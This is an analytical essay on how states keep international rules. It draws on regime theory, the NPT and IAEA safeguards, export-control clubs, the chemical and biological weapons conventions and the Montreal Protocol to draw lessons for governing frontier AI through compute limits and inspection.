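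Regimes are easier to keep than to create because they are expensive to set up. Suppose that founding the organisation costs each of the four states 15. A gain of 1 in every round is worth 10 to a state with a discount factor of 0.9, so none would pay 15 to create the organisation, though all would keep it if it already existed. A leader could pay the founding costs and later withdraw, and the four would carry on. A severe crisis can also persuade states to pay these costs. Keohane's example is the International Energy Agency, through which oil-importing countries agreed to share supplies after the oil shock of 1973–74.

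### The objection from American dominance

Keohane acknowledges that most of the institutions in his argument began under American leadership, and that hegemony sometimes plays a "crucial" part in creating regimes. The United States also sponsored the International Energy Agency, so its founding doesn't show that states can create a regime without a powerful leader. His stronger claim is that regimes survive after the leader weakens, and the 1970s offer some evidence on that.

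In August 1971 the United States broke the Bretton Woods monetary rules, which it had largely designed, by ending the exchange of dollars for gold. The International Monetary Fund survived, but the system of fixed exchange rates it had overseen collapsed within two years. If AI followed the same pattern, an international inspectorate might keep operating after the state that founded it withdrew support, even though the limit it was meant to verify had collapsed.

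Trade rules lasted better. Keohane reports that industrial countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, and grew faster than their economies in every other year. Protection did increase, but the United States often negotiated "voluntary" limits with exporting countries instead of imposing quotas, because quotas would have openly broken the rules. The rules therefore still influenced governments, although they failed to prevent much of the protection they were meant to prevent.

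In *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony* (1985), Bruce Russett questioned whether American dominance had ended at all. If it had not, the survival of these regimes hardly tests the theory. The United States still had the world's largest economy and the strongest armed forces in its alliance, and its threats later helped produce the stricter World Trade Organization. Keohane's evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that cooperation can survive a partial decline in its founder's power. It does not show that states could build or keep a demanding regime without a dominant state to support it.

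### Order in exchange for obedience

David Lake argues in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) that weaker states can follow a dominant state because they accept its authority, not only because of payments or threats. This authority rests on an exchange. The dominant state provides order, such as protection from attack and dependable rules for trade, and in return the subordinate states accept its right to give certain commands. The dominant state keeps this authority only while it provides the order and stays within the agreed limits.

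Lake found that states with closer security ties to the United States spent less on defence and were more likely to join American-led wars, as they would if they were trading support for protection. But governments that already share American aims may be more willing both to host American troops and to fight alongside them, so shared interests could explain part of the pattern.

In an earlier article, Lake argued that a partner is less likely to cheat in a more hierarchical relationship. States should then prefer hierarchy where cheating would do the most damage, which seems to favour relying on a leading power for dangerous AI. But the argument covers only cheating by the subordinate, and hierarchy gives the leader more freedom to cheat.

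John Ikenberry addresses that danger in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that followed major wars. A victorious state is strongest just after the war and expects its advantage to fade. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. The victor therefore accepts limits on its power and gives the others a voice in shared institutions. In exchange, they agree to rules that will keep favouring it after its lead shrinks. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this bargain more convincingly, because outsiders can observe and influence how they decide.

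On this account, an AI leader would have good reason to bind itself early if it expected its rivals to catch up. It would have much less reason if it expected AI to increase its lead indefinitely, because it would be giving up power now to guard against a decline it did not expect.

Sceptics can point out that the United States bound itself rather loosely. It kept a veto in the UN Security Council and a large share of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, and in 1971 it abandoned the monetary rules once they became too burdensome. These institutions may have restrained it mainly when it had little to lose by complying.

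### Who holds the leader to its own rule?

Suppose the leader from the earlier example has nine followers, but its own restraint now reduces its payoff by 20. If all ten states comply, the leader gets 120 − 20 = 100 and each follower gets 20. If the leader exempts itself while the others comply, it gets 108 and each follower gets 17. The leader will promise to comply before the agreement, but once the others have restrained themselves, it does better by breaking the promise.

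The followers could threaten to abandon the rule as well. The leader would then lose the whole 108, so the threat would work if the leader believed it. But each follower would give up 17 to punish the leader for a loss of 3. The followers would also have to act together, while the leader could threaten them one at a time. The leader might well expect them to back down.

To make its promise credible, the leader must arrange to lose more than 8 if it exempts itself. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) lists the safeguards that Lake describes, including sanctions, dispute settlement and "hostages", which are things of value that a state forfeits if it cheats. An AI leader could depend on its followers for a supply it cannot replace, or deposit money that they would keep after a breach. It could also write the rule into domestic law for its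 own courts to enforce, though a later government might repeal that law.

None of these safeguards works if the followers cannot see when the leader breaks the rules. A leader that let foreign inspectors into its commercial laboratories but not its military ones would have only partly committed itself. The exemption for a defence laboratory described earlier is the kind that a powerful state could most easily demand.

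The leader must also be willing to punish states it needs. Koremenos and colleagues note that members will impose sanctions only if they have reason to. A leader might punish a minor rival promptly but overlook the same breach by an ally that hosts its military bases or makes its chips.

### Fitting an institution to its problem

Instead of asking whether institutions matter, Koremenos and colleagues ask why they differ so much. They assume that states design institutions deliberately to serve their own goals, and they compare five features:

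- membership, or who may join;
- scope, or which issues the institution covers;
- centralisation, or how many tasks a single body performs;
- control, or how members take decisions;
- flexibility, or how the rules adapt to new circumstances.

They then offer 16 conjectures about how these features should vary with the problem states face. The conjectures rest on informal reasoning, although formal models support versions of many of them. The ones on enforcement and uncertainty matter most for AI.

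| Problem | Expected design | Possible frontier AI version |
|---|---|---|
| States are strongly tempted to cheat | Fewer members, more linked issues, more centralisation | A training limit among a few AI powers, linked to trade in chips |
| States cannot see what others are doing | More centralisation | A common inspectorate that collects and judges evidence |
| States do not know what others want | Stricter conditions for joining | Members must pass domestic laws and open their laboratories first |
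| Nobody knows how the technology will develop | More centralisation, stronger individual vetoes, more flexibility | Joint research on risks and a compute threshold that members review regularly |

Strict entry conditions work because they burden a state that plans to cheat more than one that plans to comply. NATO, for example, requires states to meet political and military standards before they join.

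Centralisation does not require an international police force. Under the OECD's convention against bribery, national courts enforce the rules against companies, while a central inspection system checks that each state polices its own firms. A frontier AI treaty could divide the work in the same way. In the World Trade Organization, an injured state needs central approval to retaliate, which keeps other members from mistaking the retaliation for a new breach.

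Flexible rules can make states more willing to join an agreement, but states may abuse the flexibility. Many trade agreements let a government suspend its obligations when imports surge. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argue that governments must give something up to use such an escape clause, or they will invoke it whenever a rule becomes inconvenient. For instance, a state that suspended an AI limit in an emergency might have to admit extra inspectors.

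Some of the conjectures conflict. They favour a small membership when states are strongly tempted to cheat, but a large one when states disagree over who gains, because more members allow more trade-offs. Koremenos and colleagues suggest keeping the group small and settling the disputes by adding issues. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty added an issue in this way, although with a wide membership, by offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Vetoes also conflict with flexibility. A veto would protect a state from an unexpected tightening of the compute threshold, but it could also stop the others from lowering the threshold after a dangerous discovery.

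Another conjecture is that the states that contribute most will demand the most control, as the permanent members of the Security Council did. In an AI institution, these would presumably be the states with the largest developers. They could use their extra votes to shield those developers, which would give the shared institution the same commitment problem as a leading power.

The framework has a serious limitation when applied to AI. Koremenos and colleagues assume that states value future cooperation enough to make an agreement possible, and they set aside crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term ones. A race for a decisive lead in AI could be such a crisis. They note that when a first strike could paralyse an opponent, enforcement matters far more than how the parties share the gains. If a secret training run could have a similar effect, inspection and rapid response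 should take priority over wide membership.

### When theory favours each arrangement

A leading power is the best prospect for securing compliance when it gains more from a rule than it loses by upholding it, and when other states depend on something it can withhold. A leader is fairly well suited to upholding a requirement for outside testing, since it can afford to pay for other countries' evaluators. It is less suited to upholding a strict limit on training, because it may have the most to lose from the limit and the strongest reason to exempt itself. Other states would need a way to penalize the leader for doing so.

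A small group has the advantage when no state gains enough to act alone, a few states account for most of the danger, and each of those states believes the agreement would collapse if it left. A strict training limit could meet these conditions if the group includes every state able to overtake the others while the limit lasts. A group of only American allies would not meet them, however well its members trusted one another, because it would leave out China.

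The case for broad institutions is strongest where the regulated activity can easily move to a country outside the rule, or where each new member makes the rule more useful to the rest. A shared definition of a serious AI incident meets the second condition, because more members would mean more reports to learn from, and hardly any state would gain by using a different definition. The case is weaker where states are strongly tempted to cheat or need to act within days.

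States could also use these arrangements in sequence. A leader could pay to found an institution, a few AI powers could accept the strictest limits, and other countries could join later. Keohane's argument supports this order, because an institution may be worth keeping even if only the leader would have paid to create it. But the other states would have to secure their share of control early, while the leader still needed their cooperation and expected its lead to fade.

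## What kept states within nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rules?

In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, the United States offered to found an institution of this kind. Under the Baruch Plan, which it presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only once the control system was working.

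The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its own veto. Negotiations stalled, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports two explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War hostility, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. It had some reason to think so, since it would have had to open its mines and stop its own work while the Americans still had their bombs. But Stalin already had a secret bomb programme and might have rejected even a fairer plan if it let foreign inspectors into the country.

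### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty works

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, required much less of the leading powers. The five states that tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must pursue negotiations on disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and in return gets access to peaceful nuclear technology.

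The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this promise through a system called safeguards, which has four steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and reports any changes.
2. Inspectors visit the facilities, measure the material, compare it with the records, and leave seals and cameras behind.
3. If the figures do not match or the state refuses access, the agency's director general reports this to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board votes on whether the state has failed to comply.
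4. The Board refers the state to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise the use of force.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the agency cannot punish anyone. Even when the Security Council orders sanctions, each country has to apply them. The five states that may keep nuclear weapons are also the Council's five permanent members, so each can veto the punishment of an ally.

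The first step used to be the weakest, because until the 1990s inspectors went almost entirely to places that governments had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the NPT, and the IAEA learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, under which states declare more of their activities and inspectors can visit undeclared sites. But states can refuse to accept it, and any member can leave the NPT with three months' notice.

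### What the superpowers added

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because the superpowers also put a great deal of pressure on individual states.

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, sorts states by how much they lost by agreeing not to build nuclear weapons. Mexico, Peru and Senegal had no nuclear-armed rival, and the benefits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than made up for what they gave up. Sweden could have built a bomb fairly quickly, but its prime minister said in 1963 that the decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. The treaty resolved that concern by restraining West Germany too. Other states joined only after a superpower offered protection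 or made threats. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined.

Verdier's model shows how the treaty, the inspectors and the superpowers fit together. Suppose that a bomb would bring a state influence over its rival worth z and cost c to build. The nuclear powers offer a reward a for joining the treaty, and they threaten a penalty d for staying out and a penalty s for cheating. Inspectors fail to catch a cheat with probability q. A state prefers joining and complying to staying out if

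a + d ≥ z − c.

If the state joins and cheats, it gains z − c, keeps the reward if nobody notices, and otherwise loses the reward and suffers the penalty. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if

(1 − q)(a + s) ≥ z − c.

For example, let z − c be 6. If the treaty's own benefits are worth 2 and exclusion is a loss of 1, the state stays out. A superpower could bring it in by adding a security guarantee worth 3. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty must be at least 7 to deter it. If they catch three-quarters, a penalty of 3 is enough. Good inspectors reduce the punishment the superpowers have to threaten, but even perfect inspectors could not keep this state from cheating if the reward and the penalty added up to less than 6.

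The United States had to pressure South Korea and Taiwan to keep them within the rules of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for a bomb. The United States got the deal cancelled by threatening to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promising to keep its troops in South Korea. It put similar pressure on Taiwan in 1975–76, but Taiwan resumed its nuclear weapons work in secret. In 1988 a Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected with evidence, and the United States then made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved.

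Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions has its biggest effect by deterring states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, which is hard to see. From the late 1970s, American law made this threat credible. States that relied on the United States for trade or protection mostly chose not to start. Those that went ahead were isolated countries with little to lose, and sanctions failed to stop them. Suppose ten states consider building a bomb. Seven depend on the United States and drop the idea, while the other three carry on despite sanctions. A count of the sanctions imposed would show three failures and miss the seven states that the threat deterred.

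Miller supports this argument with data on states around the world from 1950 to 2000. A Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, notes that nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. However, states that depend on the United States often have its protection too, so they may feel less need for a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan help to answer this objection, because both started programmes while under American protection and gave them up when continuing would have put that protection at risk.

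American pressure would have achieved less if the Soviet Union had protected every state that resisted it. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the two superpowers worked together to coerce the few states that would not comply voluntarily. This was feasible only because most states accepted the treaty's bargain. In their account, trouble with newly nuclear allies (France for the Americans, China for the Soviets) had convinced both superpowers that the spread of the bomb weakened their alliances. They support the theory with records of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it.

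The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes Coe and Vaynman's account of the motive in a review collected in Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. He argues that the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers began to cooperate because each could now destroy the other. If he is right, the United States and China would have to feel directly threatened by each other before they cooperated on AI, whereas Coe and Vaynman's account suggests they might cooperate once their own allies' AI programmes became a nuisance.

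Pressure on states to comply continued after the Cold War. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the 1995 extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that resisted could no longer play one superpower off against the other. The original treaty ran for only 25 years, so non-nuclear states could have demanded faster disarmament in return for renewing it. Instead, the United States secured a permanent extension, even though many non-nuclear states considered the treaty unjust. Verdier writes that the superpowers never kept their promise to disarm. That is a little harsh, since both cut their arsenals greatly after the 1980s, but neither came close to giving them up.

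American enforcement was also selective. Pakistan never joined the NPT, but the United States had tried for years to stop its weapons programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, then defence secretary, said the United States still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

The institution still seems to have had some influence of its own. Kaplow (2014) used data on violations of the non-proliferation rules to test whether states' compliance depends on how well others have complied before, and found strong evidence that it does. A state is more willing to give up the bomb if it can see that its neighbours have done so, and IAEA inspectors supply most of the public evidence. But that evidence also reflects superpower pressure, so the result doesn't completely separate the institution's influence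 from that of the superpowers.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and the IAEA's Board referred it to the Security Council. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors.

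That agreement broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had done their job, but the punishments were too weak. North Korea traded little with the United States, so American sanctions could do it little harm, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. Verdier adds that the loss of Soviet protection around 1990 had given North Korea a stronger reason to want a bomb.

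Iran is still a member of the NPT. An Iranian opposition group exposed its secret nuclear sites in 2002, and inspectors confirmed that it had broken its obligations. The IAEA Board referred the case to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with the Council's five permanent members and Germany to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. Every step of the safeguards procedure had worked, though the process took 13 years and relied heavily on American and European sanctions beyond those the Council imposed.

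Iran has always denied that it wanted a bomb, which may have made the agreement easier to reach. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that governments caught breaking the rules are more likely to return to compliance if they can claim they never broke them. Most nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, which makes such a claim easier to defend, and AI would offer even more excuses.

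The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran at first kept complying, as inspectors confirmed, but complied less as American sanctions grew. The agreement gave the other participants no way to penalize the United States for leaving. A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book saw the withdrawal as evidence of how tempting it is for a president to abandon commitments made by the other political party.

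The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had an unusual safeguard against cheating. UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not block the return of sanctions when Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although both refused to recognise the result.

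In June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found that Iran had not complied, because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, according to Tabnak's Persian text of the agency's November 2026 report. A September 2025 agreement to restart inspections lasted only until November.

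A second war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes, and in June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal to end it. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said an Iranian promise not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). Also in June, the Board voted 21 to 3 to demand an account of Iran's uranium, with Russia, China and Niger against and 10 states abstaining, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026). In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported. Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the NPT that month, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for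 NPT withdrawal* (2026).

By mid-November, inspectors in Iran had visited only the Bushehr power station since the latest war began. Before the 2025 strikes, the UN nuclear agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but they had not seen it for about 18 months. They also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran argued that it could not discuss inspections while the United States was threatening to attack again. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm* (2026) reported that Russia and China supported Iran, while the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no state may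 suspend its safeguards.

Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (2026) found no verified evidence that Iran had worked on a weapon while inspectors were shut out, but their absence makes that finding only slightly reassuring. The bombing destroyed much of Iran's nuclear programme, but it also led to the loss of the best information about what remained. Other governments may also notice that Iran stayed in the treaty and was attacked, whereas North Korea left, built a bomb and was not.

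### Clubs of suppliers

A leading power can also try to stop others from getting the necessary equipment, as the United States now does with advanced AI chips. This works only if other suppliers also refuse to sell. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris that kept lists of goods its members would not sell to communist countries. CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish, and any member could veto an exception to the lists.

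The United States got the others to comply mainly because it could withhold aid and technology. A 1951 law allowed it to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, although presidents regularly granted exceptions. It also controlled the resale of products that contained American technology. But when it tried on its own in 1982 to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and the United States gave up within months. Its allies would keep to lists they had approved but resisted rules that the United States imposed on them.

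CoCom's best-known breach took place in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machines for shaping submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controls. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track. The companies described the machines as simpler models that needed no special approval. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, but the Japanese government initially accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

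The United States pressed both governments to investigate, and the affair became public in 1987. Japan prosecuted employees, banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and tightened its export law. The chairman and president of the parent company, Toshiba, resigned. Congress then barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years. This was a serious penalty for companies that sold far more to the United States than to the Soviet Union, but it came too late to recover the machines. How much damage the sale did is still disputed, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

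The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of a similar failure. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, responded by agreeing on common conditions for nuclear sales. Verdier notes that the two superpowers supplied nearly all nuclear fuel until 1977. They could therefore insist that even states outside the NPT accept full inspections.

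Refusing to sell Pakistan nuclear technology slowed its weapons programme but did not stop it. Under American pressure, France cancelled the sale of a plutonium plant to Pakistan in 1978. By then Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had brought home designs for uranium centrifuges from a job in the Netherlands, and his colleagues were buying the parts one by one from European companies. Pakistan could probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s and tested several in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and each new supplier made exporting countries' restrictions less effective.

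The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no formal penalties and decides by consensus. In 2008 its strongest member, the United States, persuaded the others to make an exception for nuclear sales to India, which had never joined the NPT and had tested weapons again in 1998. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the broader club that replaced CoCom after the Cold War, also decides by consensus, which lets a single member block changes. Wasil and colleagues say that Russia, a member, has been accused of blocking updates to the lists of controlled goods.

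### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets the same rules for all 193 members. It bans chemical weapons outright and requires members to declare and destroy any stocks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction and check chemical factories. A member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

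In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, 11 years after its final deadline. The other members tolerated the delay because inspectors could see that the work was continuing, which fits the managerial view that many breaches come from a lack of time or capacity. US disarmament is also the best example of a leading military power accepting the same ban as everyone else. But chemical weapons had little value to a state with nuclear weapons and a modern air force, so the United States gave up much less than it would by abandoning its nuclear arsenal.

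Syria tested how the Chemical Weapons Convention handles a member that lies. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia, an ally, helped arrange Syria's membership to prevent them. Under OPCW supervision, Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals within roughly a year. American threats, Russian influence and international inspections together produced this considerable success.

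Syria had not declared everything, and it continued to use chemical weapons. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the OPCW held its government responsible for another sarin attack. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The United States had already fired missiles at the air base used for the attack, and it struck again with Britain and France after a chlorine attack in 2018. OPCW members voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself, which avoided the Russian veto, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The penalty was mild, but the investigations established who was responsible. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors to look for what the old government had hidden.

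### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons completely but has no inspectors. Members are supposed to consult one another about suspicions, and they can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official sponsors, but it expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory but could not prove it.

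Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leadership privately instead of making a formal complaint. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit some sites, but the visits ended within a few years. Nobody formally punished the Soviet Union or Russia.

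Inspectors might still have missed the Soviet biological weapons programme, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory use much of the same equipment. But inspections would at least have forced the Soviet Union to hide more. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it feared that inspections would expose companies' trade secrets, and AI developers could raise the same objection. The United States complied with the ban, but it had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so its compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's effect.

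### Who caught the violators

| Case | Who exposed it | Who punished it | Did the rule bind the leading power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan | Mainly American intelligence | The United States, with threats to withdraw nuclear supplies and support | No, it kept its nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | IAEA inspectors, helped by American satellite images | The United States, and the Security Council after the 2006 test | No |
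| Iran | An opposition group, then IAEA inspectors | The Security Council, the United States, Europe and Israel | No, and it left the 2015 agreement without penalty |
| Toshiba and Kongsberg | A trading company employee | Japan, Norway and the United States | Yes, but it had the most influence over the lists |
| Syria | UN and OPCW investigators | The United States, Britain and France, and mildly the OPCW | Yes, it destroyed its own stocks |
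| Soviet biological weapons | Defectors | Nobody | Yes, but it had already given them up |

Inspectors were good at checking what states declared and at confirming suspicions, but insiders, exiles and spies found several of the largest secret programmes. International bodies rarely punished violators themselves. The strongest penalties came from the United States and its allies, and worked best against states that needed something from those countries. Shared institutions made the penalties easier to justify and told the states imposing them when a country was complying again.

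Most states have agreed not to have nuclear weapons even though the United States has kept thousands, so widespread compliance evidently does not require the leading power to accept the same limits. But nearly all of those states had little use for a bomb or could rely on an ally's. States that want frontier AI for their economies would lose more by forgoing it.

### What carries over to AI

Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They make the comparison because both technologies have civilian and military uses, could harm whole societies and have set great powers against each other. Both also depend on a scarce physical input: enriched uranium or plutonium for bombs, and advanced chips for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement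 as models for a system that would stop training runs above a compute limit.

Critics reply that a nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI is useful throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies develop most of it, experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and it changes quickly and unpredictably.

A state that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power, which made the NPT's bargain possible, but a state that gives up frontier AI training might lose civilian benefits along with military ones, unless others shared their models with it. A compute limit would also need more frequent revision than a limit on nuclear material. The IAEA treats about 25 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium-235 as enough for a bomb, and that figure has barely changed in decades, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Al Ramiah and colleagues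 therefore want experts to revise their limit regularly. Theft also poses a different problem, because a stolen model can be copied endlessly, while stolen uranium can make only a limited number of bombs.

The involvement of private companies may matter less for compliance than critics suggest. Companies built the equipment in the Toshiba case, and chemical weapons inspectors routinely visit private factories. Frontier developers are also few and need large data centres, so they are easier to find than a small biological laboratory.

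Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can also learn from failures. Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb, despite its extreme secrecy. He concludes that a leading AI project could not count on a long lead to solve safety problems, because rivals would learn its main ideas. If he is right, there is a weak basis for a strategy in which one developer gets far ahead and then sets rules for everyone.

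Boudreaux and colleagues compare the Baruch Plan of 1946 with the NPT of 1968. The Baruch Plan would have restrained a rival that was still behind. The NPT became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what a stable balance would look like. Even then, the nuclear record suggests that two leading AI powers would agree more easily on limits for other countries than for themselves.

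## What do ozone, money-laundering and other treaties show about compliance?

The leading producers of ozone-destroying chemicals accepted limits on themselves. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the United States, the European Community and Japan agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. CFCs drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Later amendments required rich countries to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries to stop by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and its members have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it originally covered.

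Downs and colleagues attributed most good compliance records to how little the treaties demanded. That explanation doesn't fit a treaty that ended a worldwide industry, although the industry proved easier to replace than most people had expected.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade CFCs with non-members, or buy products from them that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member is exempt from the ban if it shows that it keeps to the treaty's limits. The members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. They dropped the idea in 1993 because customs officers could not have told these goods from any others. A ban on products designed with the help of an unevaluated AI model would have the same weakness.

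Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to meet each of the early limits. China and India still refused to join, because they did not want to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs of switching, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in spending. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers on its board, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group, so the countries that pay cannot set the terms alone.

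Under the ozone treaty, a state that expects to miss a target can report itself, and other members or the secretariat can report it too. A committee of ten members then looks for the cause and agrees on a plan with the state, usually with yearly targets. The full membership can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the state's privileges, including its right to trade in ozone-depleting chemicals as a member.

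Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members made aid depend on regular reports and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, over its objections. Donors then paid Russian factories to close, and CFC production there ended in 2000. The case gives some support to both the managerial view, through the money, and the enforcement view, through the restrictions. The money probably mattered more, since Russia's economy had collapsed, but the restrictions gave it a reason to keep to the plan.

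### American leadership and new chemicals

The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, almost a decade before the Montreal Protocol, and later pressed the European Community to accept deep cuts. Members of Congress proposed trade restrictions against countries that did not follow. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would cost the country $21 billion but bring Americans well over $1 trillion in benefits even if no other state joined, mostly because fewer of them would die of skin cancer. This made the United States close to the benevolent leader in hegemonic stability theory, a state that gains even by acting alone. But it could not have saved the ozone layer alone, because other countries made most of the world's CFCs.

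Industry also changed sides. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, began supporting international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It expected to sell more expensive substitutes, which customers would not buy while CFCs remained legal.

Substitutes helped the ozone treaty succeed by making compliance cheap, and the prospect of regulation helped to create them. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed the work when regulation became likely again. According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, some researchers still describe ozone as a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning that its members wanted much the same thing, and use this to explain why those members met their targets so quickly.

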